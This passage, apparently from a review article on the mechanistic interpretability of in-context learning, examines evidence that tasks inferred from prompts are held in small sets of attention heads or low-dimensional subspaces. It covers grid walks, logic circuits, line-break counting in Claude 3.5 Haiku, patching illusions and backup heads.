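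Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. A plot of their principal components showed a shapeless cloud before the mixing and a clear 4 by 4 grid after one round. In Llama, the state at a single position tended to lie between the average for the current word and the average for the preceding one, as the explanation predicts. The model may therefore represent only a word and its predecessor at each position, and the whole grid may appear only when a researcher averages over many positions.

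To test the explanation, Arditi ranked Llama's 1,024 heads by how strongly they behaved as induction heads or previous-token heads, then set the outputs of the top-ranked ones to zero.

| Heads set to zero | Accuracy | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 90% | Clear grid |
| 32 random heads | about 85% | Not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 60% | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 40% | Grid remains |
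| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 60% | Not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 30% | Grid disrupted |

Removing the induction heads left the grid in place but more than halved the accuracy, so having the geometry isn't enough for the model to predict well. Removing the previous-token heads destroyed both the grid and the accuracy. Arditi found no case in which the grid disappeared and the model still predicted well, so the ablations don't rule out that the model uses the geometry.

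Two of the model's 1,024 heads account for about a third of the accuracy. If Arditi is right, these heads help the model look up pairs of words in the prompt, and the graph exists only as the collection of those pairs. The heads would then not hold a latent concept, although their large effect seems to support the claim that a few heads hold a model's grasp of a task.

Arditi also notes some gaps in the explanation. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, yet the grid becomes clear only after many words. Real heads also transform what they copy, whereas the calculation with random vectors just adds it. Copying pairs is enough for this task, so the result may not extend to tasks that require more.

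### Moving and deleting the map

If the model uses the grid, changing a word's position on it should change the prediction. Park and colleagues tested this by changing the state at the last word so that its first two principal components matched those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Matching three components raised the figure to 68%. Park and colleagues call the causal relationship strong but incomplete.

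Copying could explain this result too. The components that place words on the grid also distinguish the words from one another. If the altered state resembles the state for "car", the induction heads may find earlier occurrences of "car" and copy the words that followed. The prediction would then change as expected even if the model didn't use any distance or direction on the grid.

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, combined the plots from ten walks on the same grid into one three-dimensional subspace and removed it from the model's activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random dimensions left it at 89.7%. Removing the 32 strongest copying heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the subspace as well reduced it to 20%, close to chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the copying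 heads help the model, rather than a by-product.

This is evidence that the three dimensions matter, but the random control is weak because, as with the 34 factual relations, a few random directions contain almost none of the state. The deleted subspace contains some of the largest differences between the 16 words, so removing it may simply make the current word harder for the model to identify.

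Ransome's comparison of different walks is more informative about the subspace claim. The subspaces were very similar when the words kept their positions in the graph, but barely aligned when the same words moved to new positions. The map is low-dimensional each time, but its directions change with the layout, so monitoring it would require finding them again for each layout.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to distinguish copying from inference by mixing walks on two graphs, a grid and a ring, over the same 16 words. When half the text came from each graph, plots of the averaged vectors showed both structures, in subspaces at right angles to each other. The researchers argue that copying would have produced a single blended structure. That doesn't follow, because if each word's vector absorbs some of its neighbours from both graphs, both patterns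 can survive in the sum along different directions. Their numerical measure doesn't support their argument either. For the ring, a normalised version of the Dirichlet energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the prompt grew, when a better fit should have lowered it, and the change was smaller than the reported uncertainty.

They also copied the state at the last word from a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended with the same word. At layer 30, this transferred 98.7% of the model's preference for grid neighbours over ring neighbours. The model also favoured neighbours whose links to the last word never appeared in the ring prompt. But the state came from a 1,400-word walk on a grid with 24 links, so the walk had crossed each link about 58 times on average. The copied state probably already contained the predicted words, because layer 30 is so close to the output.

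Kowalyshyn and colleagues' steering experiment is harder to dismiss. They computed the average difference between states on grid prompts and ring prompts, then added it to new ring prompts. This moved the predictions 45% of the way towards those for the grid, while random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to represent something about which graph it is on. However, the added direction had much less effect on links missing from the prompt, which the model can't predict by copying. They conclude that copying and inference operate together. This is plausible, but copying alone could explain most of their evidence.

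### A concept subspace in Llama-3.1 70B

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies larger models and provides better evidence that a model uses a subspace, although the concepts come from training and not from the prompt. It uses a reverse dictionary task, in which the examples pair descriptions with words, such as "dried grape" with "raisin", and the model has to name the object in a new description. Llama-3.1 70B was right 75% of the time with one example and 88% with 24.

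Xu and colleagues looked for patterns across concepts that persisted from layer 38 to layer 79, and found a shared subspace with 1,180 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. To test whether the model uses this subspace, they corrupted part of the prompt, restored only the part of the normal state that lies in the subspace at one layer, and measured how much of the right word's lost log-probability this recovered.

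| Part of the prompt corrupted | Best recovery | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the examples | 91% | about 40 |
| Words in the examples | 88% | about 40 |
| Description in the query | 98% | about 42 |

Random subspaces of the same size recovered far less. Keeping only the identified subspace preserved nearly normal performance at most layers. Removing it lowered the log-probability of the right word by a little over 1 at the most sensitive layers, cutting the probability to about a third of its original value. The subspace is therefore largely sufficient, but the model can also reach the answer in other ways.

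When Xu and colleagues corrupted the examples, the heads with statistically significant effects were mostly in layers 17 to 40, where the subspace forms, and the earlier ones attended mainly to the examples. When they corrupted the query, the significant heads were mostly later, in layers 33 to 42, with a few more in the last layers. Individual heads contributed less in the larger models, which suggests that larger models spread the work over more heads. This is some evidence against the claim that a few heads hold a model's grasp of a task.

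At 1,180 dimensions, the subspace isn't especially small either. The states for the 1,854 objects in the full dataset could vary along at most 1,853 dimensions. Recovery kept improving as Xu and colleagues increased the number of dimensions from 64 to 2,048. The result also depends on the model. In Qwen2.5 3B, random subspaces often did as well as or better than the concept subspace.

As with the 34 factual relations, the latent concept is hard to separate from the answer. Once the model has inferred the concept of a raisin, it has little left to do except write the word. Xu and colleagues showed that a state's position in the subspace affects the output. They took the difference between two concepts under one set of examples, rotated it to fit the subspace under another set, and added it there. This shifted the model's preference from one word to the other almost as well as a difference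 taken from that second set.

So the relations between concepts stay much the same from prompt to prompt, and a researcher can use them. But the model can name a raisin without them, just by converting one position into one word. To find the word two steps below "apple" on a grid, it would have to use the relation between two positions.

### Forcing a model to infer the latent variable

*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (ICML 2025) tests whether a model does better when it has to form the latent variable. It compares two kinds of transformer, both trained from scratch. The ordinary kind can compare a query directly with every example. In the other kind, one network compresses the examples into a short vector, and a second network answers using only that vector and the query. This bottleneck prevents the model from comparing the query directly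 with the examples.

The tasks included regression, classification, visual pattern puzzles from IQ tests, and predicting how cells respond when some of their genes are switched off. On data similar to the training data, the two kinds of model did about equally well. The researchers then tested regression and classification on queries spread three times as widely as in training, and the reasoning tasks on new combinations of familiar rules or conditions. The bottleneck brought no general benefit in these tests, and the ordinary transformers did slightly better on regression.

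The bottleneck had captured the latent variable. In most tasks, a linear probe could recover it from the short vector, and editing the vector changed the answers as it should. Explicitly training the vector to match the true variable hardly helped. But replacing the second network with the correct formula let the models solve most of the tasks, even on unfamiliar data.

Linear regression, for example, multiplies each number in the query by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are 2 and 3, the query (10, 10) should give 50. A model can infer both weights correctly and still get this wrong if it has only learned to approximate the multiplication for small numbers. Finding a latent variable in a model, such as these weights, therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it correctly to new cases.

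The researchers also searched the ordinary transformers for activations they could edit in the same way, but found none. These models solved the familiar problems equally well, so they either didn't use the latent variable or held it in a form the search couldn't isolate. Either possibility would count against a claim that every successful model keeps the latent variable in one small, editable place.

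### Readable structure and used structure

The grid task can't easily show whether a model uses its map, because the model can give valid answers by copying. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models questions they couldn't answer by copying. They call a representation deployable in a given context if it causally affects the model's response, and inert if it is readable but has no such effect.

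Each prompt gave three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B a random walk, followed by examples of a rule. For the rule "go two steps down", each example paired a starting word with the word two places below it. The paired words are never adjacent in the walk, so a model has to combine links or use something like a map rather than look up what followed the starting word.

The models' representations reflected the grid, but the models did poorly. Their best results were around 40%, on the 4 by 4 grid, and even that may overstate how much they used the grid. It has eight pairs of words that are two steps apart vertically, and each of the 16 words belongs to exactly one pair. The prompt showed six of the pairs and asked about a seventh, so only three words had not appeared in it. A model that picked one of those three at random would be right a third of the time.

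Learning the rule was only part of the difficulty. When Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates in the prompt, accuracy was much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the same grid. In the original version, which didn't state the coordinates, the words' representations also reflected the grid less faithfully once the words appeared in the examples of the rule. Longer walks didn't help.

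The models did well at predicting an ordinary neighbour when they continued the walk directly, but struggled even with this when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a separate reply. The grid was about equally visible in their representations in both cases. Copying would explain the difference, because an induction head looks for earlier occurrences of the current token, and at the start of a reply that token is not a word from the walk.

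Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Two Gemini 2.5 models answered almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates, so they could apply the rule once they had a usable map. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may build such maps more reliably. If they build them in their written reasoning, the map will be in the text as well as the activations, and a small internal subspace may no longer be the best place to look for it.

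A plot or a probe can show only that a structure can be read from a model. To show that the model computes with it, researchers have to change the structure and get the answer the changed structure implies, in a case where copying or a stored answer would give a different answer. The experiment on the small transformer that added an unstated constant came close to this, because moving the model's state along a line made it add intermediate constants. No experiment on the word grid has yet done the equivalent, such as moving a word on the map and showing that the model's answer to "two steps down" changes to match.

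## Multi-step logic and line breaking

Researchers have traced more of a model's computation in two other tasks, solving small logic problems and deciding where to end a line of text. Both require several steps before the model writes its next token. In the logic problems, a few attention heads account for most of the measured effect. In line breaking, the important quantities lie in low-dimensional subspaces, but many heads contribute to the computation.

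### Thirteen heads for a logic problem

Before the puzzles about cities, Hong had led a study of propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "implies". Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, gave three models problems of this kind:

- Rules: K or L implies M. N implies P.
- Facts: K is true, L is false and N is true.
- Query: M.

The prompt began with four or six solved problems, from which the models learned to answer with a short proof that starts from the relevant fact, here "K is true". The researchers studied the moment just before the model writes "K". By then the model must have found the rule that ends in M, checked the facts about K and L, and chosen the true one. Unlike the country in the city puzzles, the rules and facts are all in the prompt, but the model has to work out which of them matter.

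To find the heads involved, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues changed the query from M to P, so that the proof should start with "N". They patched heads from this altered run into the normal one. In Gemma-2-9B, 13 heads stood out, and they fell into four groups. The last column shows the attention pattern of one head from each group, excluding attention to the solved examples.

| Group | Heads | Apparent role | Attention of one head |
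|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | Find the rule that ends in the queried letter | Over 85% on that rule's conclusion |
| Mover | 3 | Copy the result to the last token | About 50% on the queried letter |
| Fact-processing | 4 | Find the relevant fact | About 60% on the right fact |
| Decision | 2 | Select the letter to write | About 80% on the right letter |

These 13 heads are 1.9% of the model's 672. Mistral-7B has the same four groups, with 14 heads out of 1,024. Narrower swaps supported the groups' proposed roles. For example, the researchers reversed the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged but should cause a head that finds a rule by its position to pick the wrong one. Patching the keys in the rules section had the largest effect on the rule-locating heads.

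To test whether the heads are sufficient, the researchers ran the normal prompt but froze every other head, from the query onwards, at its output from the altered prompt. A score of 1 means the model still prefers "K" to "N" as strongly as usual, and −1 means it prefers "N" to "K" just as strongly.

| Heads left to run normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four groups | 0.94 | 0.98 |
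| All but rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All but mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All but fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All but decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

So the small set is nearly sufficient, and it stops working if any group is missing. That failure is weaker evidence that an intact model needs each group, because the frozen heads could not compensate.

The test also misses much of the model's computation. The two prompts are identical up to the query, so anything the model computes from the rules and facts before that point is the same in both runs. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues acknowledge this and define the circuit narrowly, as the components that depend on the query. They also let the MLPs run freely. The 13 heads therefore take the model from the query to the answer, but the model needs more than these heads to solve the problem.

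The researchers didn't test longer chains of rules, so there are only hints about how the number of heads might grow on harder problems. They tested the two smaller models only on "or" problems, but tested Gemma-2-27B on "and" as well, and it had additional heads that attended to those two words. Another variable might require more heads, or a larger model might just have more specialised ones. On the other hand, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral reused their rule-locating and decision heads when they had to cite the rule in the next part of the proof. If models reuse heads at every step, a long proof may need few more heads than a short one.

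They also trained three-layer transformers on the same problems. These models were almost perfectly accurate but mixed the steps together, and a partial answer was already readable after the second layer. Clean separation of the steps in a large model therefore doesn't imply the same in a small one, or vice versa.

Chen, Yan and Pan (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the range to 11 kinds of logical rule and to two-step problems. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, they found similar types of head for one-step and two-step problems. But they identified the types mostly by where the heads attend, and didn't look for the smallest sufficient set of heads. They left chains of three or more steps to future work.

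Chen and colleagues also found that setting MLP outputs to zero had clear effects, whereas Hong, Dikkala and colleagues found that most MLPs hardly mattered. The methods probably explain much of the difference, because ablation also detects components that don't depend on the query.

### Counting characters along a curve

Emails, source code and scanned documents often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, does this. (A manifold is a smooth shape, such as a curve or a surface.) The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, which makes the width a latent concept. It also has to work out how long the current line is, because it receives tokens rather than characters.

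In one of their prompts, lines can hold 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", would add ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. That would bring the line to 52, so the model should start a new line.

The researchers wrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then averaged the residual stream in an early layer for each of the 150 possible character counts. Six principal components explained 95% of the variance in these averages, which could have varied along as many as 149 dimensions. The averages form a twisting curve, much like the helices that models use to represent numbers.

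A curve makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart, as with numbers, but it also helps the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. If the count *c* and the width *w* were positions on a line, the score would be proportional to

*c* × *w*.

With 45 characters on the line, the score is 2,250 for a width of 50 and 3,600 for a width of 80. It is higher when more room is left, so it can't signal that the line is about to end.

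Now suppose that each number is an angle on a circle. The head's weights can rotate one circle relative to the other, so that the score is, for example,

cos(2π(*c* + 5 − *w*)/200).

With 45 characters on the line, this gives a score of 1 for a width of 50 and 0.59 for a width of 80. The score is highest when five characters remain, whatever the width. This example is simplified, but Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" in Claude that rotate the curve for the count in this way and line it up with a similar curve for the width. As the line nears its end, a boundary head attends strongly to the previous newline.

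A single boundary head can't tell precisely how many characters are left in the line. One head's strongest signal was nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Claude uses several of these heads, usually about three in a layer, which respond at different distances from the end of the line. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum is a curve in two dimensions that separates all the distances. Later in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

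### Changing the count

To test whether Claude uses the six dimensions, Gurnee and colleagues changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing the subspace across many texts had a large effect on predictions only when the next token was a newline.

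This avoids the main weakness of the patches for the 34 factual relations, which may have copied the answer itself. The inserted activation represents a count averaged over many texts, and later layers still have to compare that count with the line width and the length of the next word. However, the researchers demonstrate changing the count on only one prompt, so it isn't clear how reliably this works.

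They also used the mechanism to predict a mistake the model would make. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and those that disrupted the prediction most were mostly related to code.

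### One small subspace, many heads

Claude needs several heads to build the curve for the character count. In the first layer, each important head attends to the previous newline for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough estimate of the number of tokens in the line. The head multiplies that estimate by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for longer or shorter tokens. Heads in the second layer refine the result.

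The combined output of five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. With 11 heads from the first two layers, this rose to 0.97. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost along a line, and only the sum is strongly curved. An attention head adds up weighted inputs and applies a linear transformation, so it can't produce much more curvature than its inputs already have. Several heads together can produce more because each contributes in a different direction.

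This is close to the imagined case in which a hundred heads contribute to one direction. The subspace claim fits the character count well, but no single head holds the count. Eleven heads may still be a small share of the model's heads, though Gurnee and colleagues don't give the total, and those 11 cover only the counting. The model also needs boundary heads in several layers, and it computes the line width with a partly different set of heads. The researchers report removing subspaces rather than these heads, so their results don't show how many heads the model could lose before it failed.

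It is also unclear how far the geometry extends to other tasks. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar) looked in three open models for similar curves representing bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of a number. Clear curves appeared when the model could get the value from the token itself. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

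That is evidence against extending the subspace claim to harder tasks. However, counting the characters in a line also requires information from many positions, and Claude's curve is clear. Familiarity may matter more, because fixed-width text is common in training data and the model is good at it. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) compared several open models on the same task and found that size alone didn't determine how well they predicted line breaks.

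### When the working is in the text

Current models solve most hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, which makes the conjecture harder to test. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps. If a model answers at once, its activations have to hold any intermediate results it uses, but a model that writes out the proof can read earlier results back from the text. Its activations may then represent only the current step at any moment. The same few heads could also serve all 20 steps, so finding a small circuit wouldn't mean that those heads hold the whole task.

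*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studied the steps of deduction separately. The researchers gave models worked examples, then a new problem with 8 to 18 facts and rules. The model had to list what it had proved so far, choose facts from the list, apply a rule and add the conclusion. Even in this fixed format, Qwen3-8B got only about 65% of steps right and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 50%.

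The models were least certain at three kinds of decision: which fact to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply. For each decision, patching about 3% of the heads at that position into a corrupted run restored most of the model's normal behaviour. Corrupting those heads in a normal run largely removed the behaviour. Removing the heads sharply reduced accuracy on two standard deduction benchmarks, while removing the same number of random heads had little effect. The models could still write in the right format without them. General-knowledge scores fell less, but enough to suggest that the heads also have other uses.

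These results support the claim about attention heads for single decisions, but less well for the task as a whole. Heads that read the facts and rules were in earlier layers, and their effects were more spread out. Nguyen and colleagues also varied the search order in the examples. Some explored all the nearby conclusions first, while others followed one chain as far as possible. The prompt never states this strategy, so it is the part of the task most like a latent concept. They found heads that responded to it, but these heads had weaker effects that varied more between models and prompt formats.

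There is less evidence that a model depends on a small set of heads when it reasons freely. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning. They looked for "receiver heads", which focus on a few earlier sentences, often ones where the model makes a plan or reconsiders a result. They removed different numbers of these heads and tested the model 16 times on each of 32 difficult mathematics problems. For comparison, they removed other heads from the same layers.

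| Heads removed, of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 128 (7%) | No significant change | No significant change |
| 256 (13%) | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 (27%) | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The two groups differed significantly only when 512 heads were removed. Receiver heads seem to matter more than average, but the model can lose many of them and still solve most of the problems it solved before. This could be because other heads do the same work, or because the model corrects mistakes it has written. The experiment doesn't rule out a small essential set. Bogdan and colleagues chose heads by their attention patterns rather than their effect on the answer, so they could have left in place a dozen important heads with a different pattern.

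There is even less evidence on subspaces. No published experiment appears to have isolated a small subspace that holds an inferred task throughout a long piece of written reasoning, then shown that changing that subspace changes the solution as predicted.

### Has anyone measured circuit size against difficulty?

No study seems to have made one task steadily harder for a pretrained model and counted the heads the model needs at each level of difficulty. The nearest substitute is comparing the circuits researchers have found for different tasks.

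| Task | Model | Heads | Share of all heads | What the heads achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word tasks | GPT-J | 10 | 2.2% | 57.5% accuracy without examples |
| Adding an unstated constant | Llama-3-8B-instruct | 3 | 0.3% | 79% accuracy without examples |
| Finding a place's country | Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 0.1% | Swapped country's answer in the top ten at least 73% of the time |
| Adding two stated numbers | GPT-J | 20 | 4.5% | 83.9% of the effect of all heads |
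| Logic with one relevant rule | Gemma-2-9B | 13 | 1.9% | 94% of the normal logit difference |
| One decision in a written proof | Several | Not stated | About 3% | Most of the normal behaviour |

The shares don't rise steadily with difficulty. Even if they did, the comparison would prove little, because the models and the tests applied to the heads differ. A researcher who requires 94% of an effect will usually need more heads than one who accepts 58%.

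*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits for copying repeated text contain 3 to 11 heads in models with 124 million to about a billion active parameters. This shows that a circuit needn't grow with the model, but the task was equally easy throughout. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) varies the difficulty by using puzzles with longer or shorter chains of family relationships. Models used more layers to combine information across tokens as the chains grew longer, but the study doesn't count heads.

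*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) suggests that the growth may depend on how a model solves the problem. If it applies rules one after another, the number of features it has to track at once grows only in proportion to the number of conditions in each rule. It can finish in fewer layers by merging rules into larger ones, but then the number of heads and the dimensions per head may have to grow exponentially with the number of conditions. A few heads could still be enough if the growth is proportional, but not if it is exponential. It isn't known which strategy large pretrained models use for long deductions when they can't write down the steps.

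## How to test the claim on a harder task

Researchers could settle the question by making one task harder in steps and counting the heads and dimensions a model needs at each step. They already have methods for all of these measurements. It is harder to choose the task and to rule out other explanations when a small set of heads or directions seems sufficient.

In a suitable task, each example might contain a list of ten English words in random order, one from each of ten categories (an animal, a food, a tool and so on). The answer is the word from one category, translated into one of ten languages. In one prompt every answer might be the animal in Spanish, and in another the food in German. The prompt doesn't state the category or the language, so both are latent variables, and together they give 100 possible rules. Because the lists are random, training text is unlikely to link a list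 to its answer.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Use known latent variables, and vary one while the others stay fixed | Believing that a head carries the category when it carries the language |
| Choose heads or directions on one set of prompts and score them on prompts with other words | Keeping components that did well by chance |
| Patch between prompts that end in different lists | Mistaking the finished answer for the rule |
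| Insert the chosen components, then remove them in a separate test | Calling a component necessary when it is only sufficient, or the reverse |
| Repeat with random components of equal size, and with ones chosen for an unrelated task | Crediting the choice of components with an effect that any change of that size would have |
| Change the format of the question | Mistaking a trigger for one format for the concept itself |
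| Repeat in several families of models | Generalising from the habits of one model |

The study of 34 factual relations used both kinds of control, but it patched only between runs on the same query. In the list task, patching between different lists can distinguish between five explanations. Suppose the normal prompt follows the rule "food, in German" and ends with a list that includes "rice" and "dog", so the right answer is "Reis". The alternative prompt follows "animal, in Spanish" and ends with a list that includes "horse", so its answer is "caballo". A researcher then patches some heads or directions from the alternative run into the normal one.

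| What the patch carries | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Reis |
| The finished answer | caballo |
| The category only | Hund |
| The language only | arroz |
| The whole rule | perro |

If the model answers "perro", which appears in neither prompt, the patch has probably transferred the rule. Unlike a probe result alone, this would also be evidence that later layers use the rule.

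### Patches that open an unused pathway

A patch along a chosen direction can change the answer as predicted even if the model never uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = *x*.

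Only the third number both varies with the input and affects the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always zero, though changing it could change the output.

The network's state is (1, 0, 1) on an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) on an input of 5. Suppose we patch the second state into the first, but only along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. Their sum has to rise from 1 to 5, so the patch adds 2 to each and the state becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the patch didn't change the third number, the only one the network normally uses.

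Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the milk to", which should end in "Mary", and looked for a direction that records which name came first. They used distributed alignment search, which keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the answer as intended. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong name in the model's output scores. Above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average.

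| Location | Trained direction | Without the part that later components ignore | Everything at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP seems to matter, but copying the MLP's entire activation slightly strengthens the right answer. A separate test set doesn't reveal the problem, because Makelov and colleagues had already tested the direction on new names and sentence patterns. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

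Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see such effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They show that a correct direction can fail the check in the third column. In the small network, the direction of the third number is clearly correct, but removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves only 20% of its effect. They also note that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure.

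Both objections are reasonable, but they don't explain why the effect disappears when the patch includes the whole MLP. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel each other. They think this is unlikely, partly because the random weights gave similar results. Comparing the effect of patching a subspace with the effect of patching everything at its location is therefore a better check than removing the ignored part.

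Even in the residual stream, a trained direction can give misleading results. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that the trained direction there changed the preferred name in 74.8% of cases, while copying the whole state did so in only 54.8%. A direction trained to have a large effect can therefore have a larger effect than the model's own activations. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a search combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with another that steers the output.

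Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream and checking each direction's role in other ways. The 73 dimensions for factual relations meet this standard fairly well, because they lie in the residual stream and patching them restored less of the lost accuracy than patching the whole state did. Trained task vectors are easier to doubt on these grounds.

### Heads that cover for one another

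A short list of heads can leave out much of the mechanism. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over. In the sentences about Mary and John, three heads in GPT-2 Small normally help write the right name. When Gong, Lu and colleagues removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the logit difference between the names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, and eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

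Removing one head at a time would make the backups look unimportant. Gong and colleagues instead measured each head's effect twice and ranked heads by

growth = effect of removal after the main heads are gone − effect of removal while they are present.

This method ranked a backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model. Removing three different heads instead did similar damage but lowered the figure to about 40%, so the method doesn't just detect heads that react to any disturbance. Its advantage was less clear in eight other models tested on repeated text. The heads it selected completed the circuit better than random heads in all eight, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

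Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on when something breaks. They argue that these components already work against the main signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal merely releases them. If λ is the strength of the main signal, a component's contribution to the right answer is

*own* + γλ,

where *own* is what it contributes without that signal and γ is a fixed number. The normal strength is 1, removal sets it to 0, and −1 reverses it. In an invented example, *own* is 1 and γ is −3. The component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone, so it looks as though it has woken up, but nothing about it has changed.

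Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components in four models on a task of judging statements true or false. Of these, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence for their account, though their main experiments concern individual neurons and similar directions more than whole heads. It also affects how to remove a head, because setting its output to zero, to an average or to its value from another prompt changes the signal by different amounts. Researchers should therefore test several strengths.

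Neither team studied rules that a model infers from examples. An informal experiment posted online suggests that similar redundancy occurs there. The experiment gave Llama-3-8B pairs such as (28, 59) and (13, 29), which follow the rule "double it and add 3". Removing every head in layers 10 and 11 hardly changed the model's answer, but the earliest layer from which a patch transferred the rule moved from 12 to 14.

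An experiment should report both how many heads must be inserted to produce the behaviour and how many must be removed to destroy it, because redundancy can make these numbers differ. Suppose a model has three groups of ten heads, and any one group can supply the rule. Inserting ten heads would produce the behaviour, but a researcher would have to remove all 30 to destroy it.

### Is a head the right unit?

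Counting heads makes most sense if each head does one job and no job is spread across several heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt both conditions in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They trained a replacement for each attention layer, made of many small units that each write along a single direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads in a layer, and only 128 are active at any token.

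About a quarter of the units He and colleagues found draw on several of the original heads. In Pythia-160M, for example, two heads contribute almost equally to a unit that helps the model repeat the word "you". A single head can also have several jobs, and they cite earlier work on heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also deal with acronyms and copying.

The smaller units can make a mechanism easier to follow. When Llama-3.1-8B reads "36+62=", three units carry the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. The code for an unstated constant similarly separates a number's size from its units digit.

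The GPT-2 experiments show that testing heads one at a time can miss a function that several heads share, making it look as if attention plays no part. Wu and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that transferred the order of the names about 70% of the time. But when they trained a direction on any single head in the relevant layer, the success rate was 0%, and the two most important heads together reached less than 20%.

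Replacing heads with smaller units doesn't solve the counting problem, because the number of units depends on how many the researcher allows and how well they reproduce the original layer. Reporting the number of heads, the number of units, and the number of dimensions in the heads' combined output would be safer. The number of dimensions is the same however the work is divided among the heads.

### Vectors that pass the checks but do another task

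A vector that raises accuracy may still make the model perform a different task from the intended one. A 2026 experiment described on an online forum extracted function vectors from Llama-3.2-3B for naming the month *k* months later. If *k* is 3, "April" should give "July". Some vectors came from prompts that used all 12 months and others from prompts that used only a few, with the same number of examples in every prompt.

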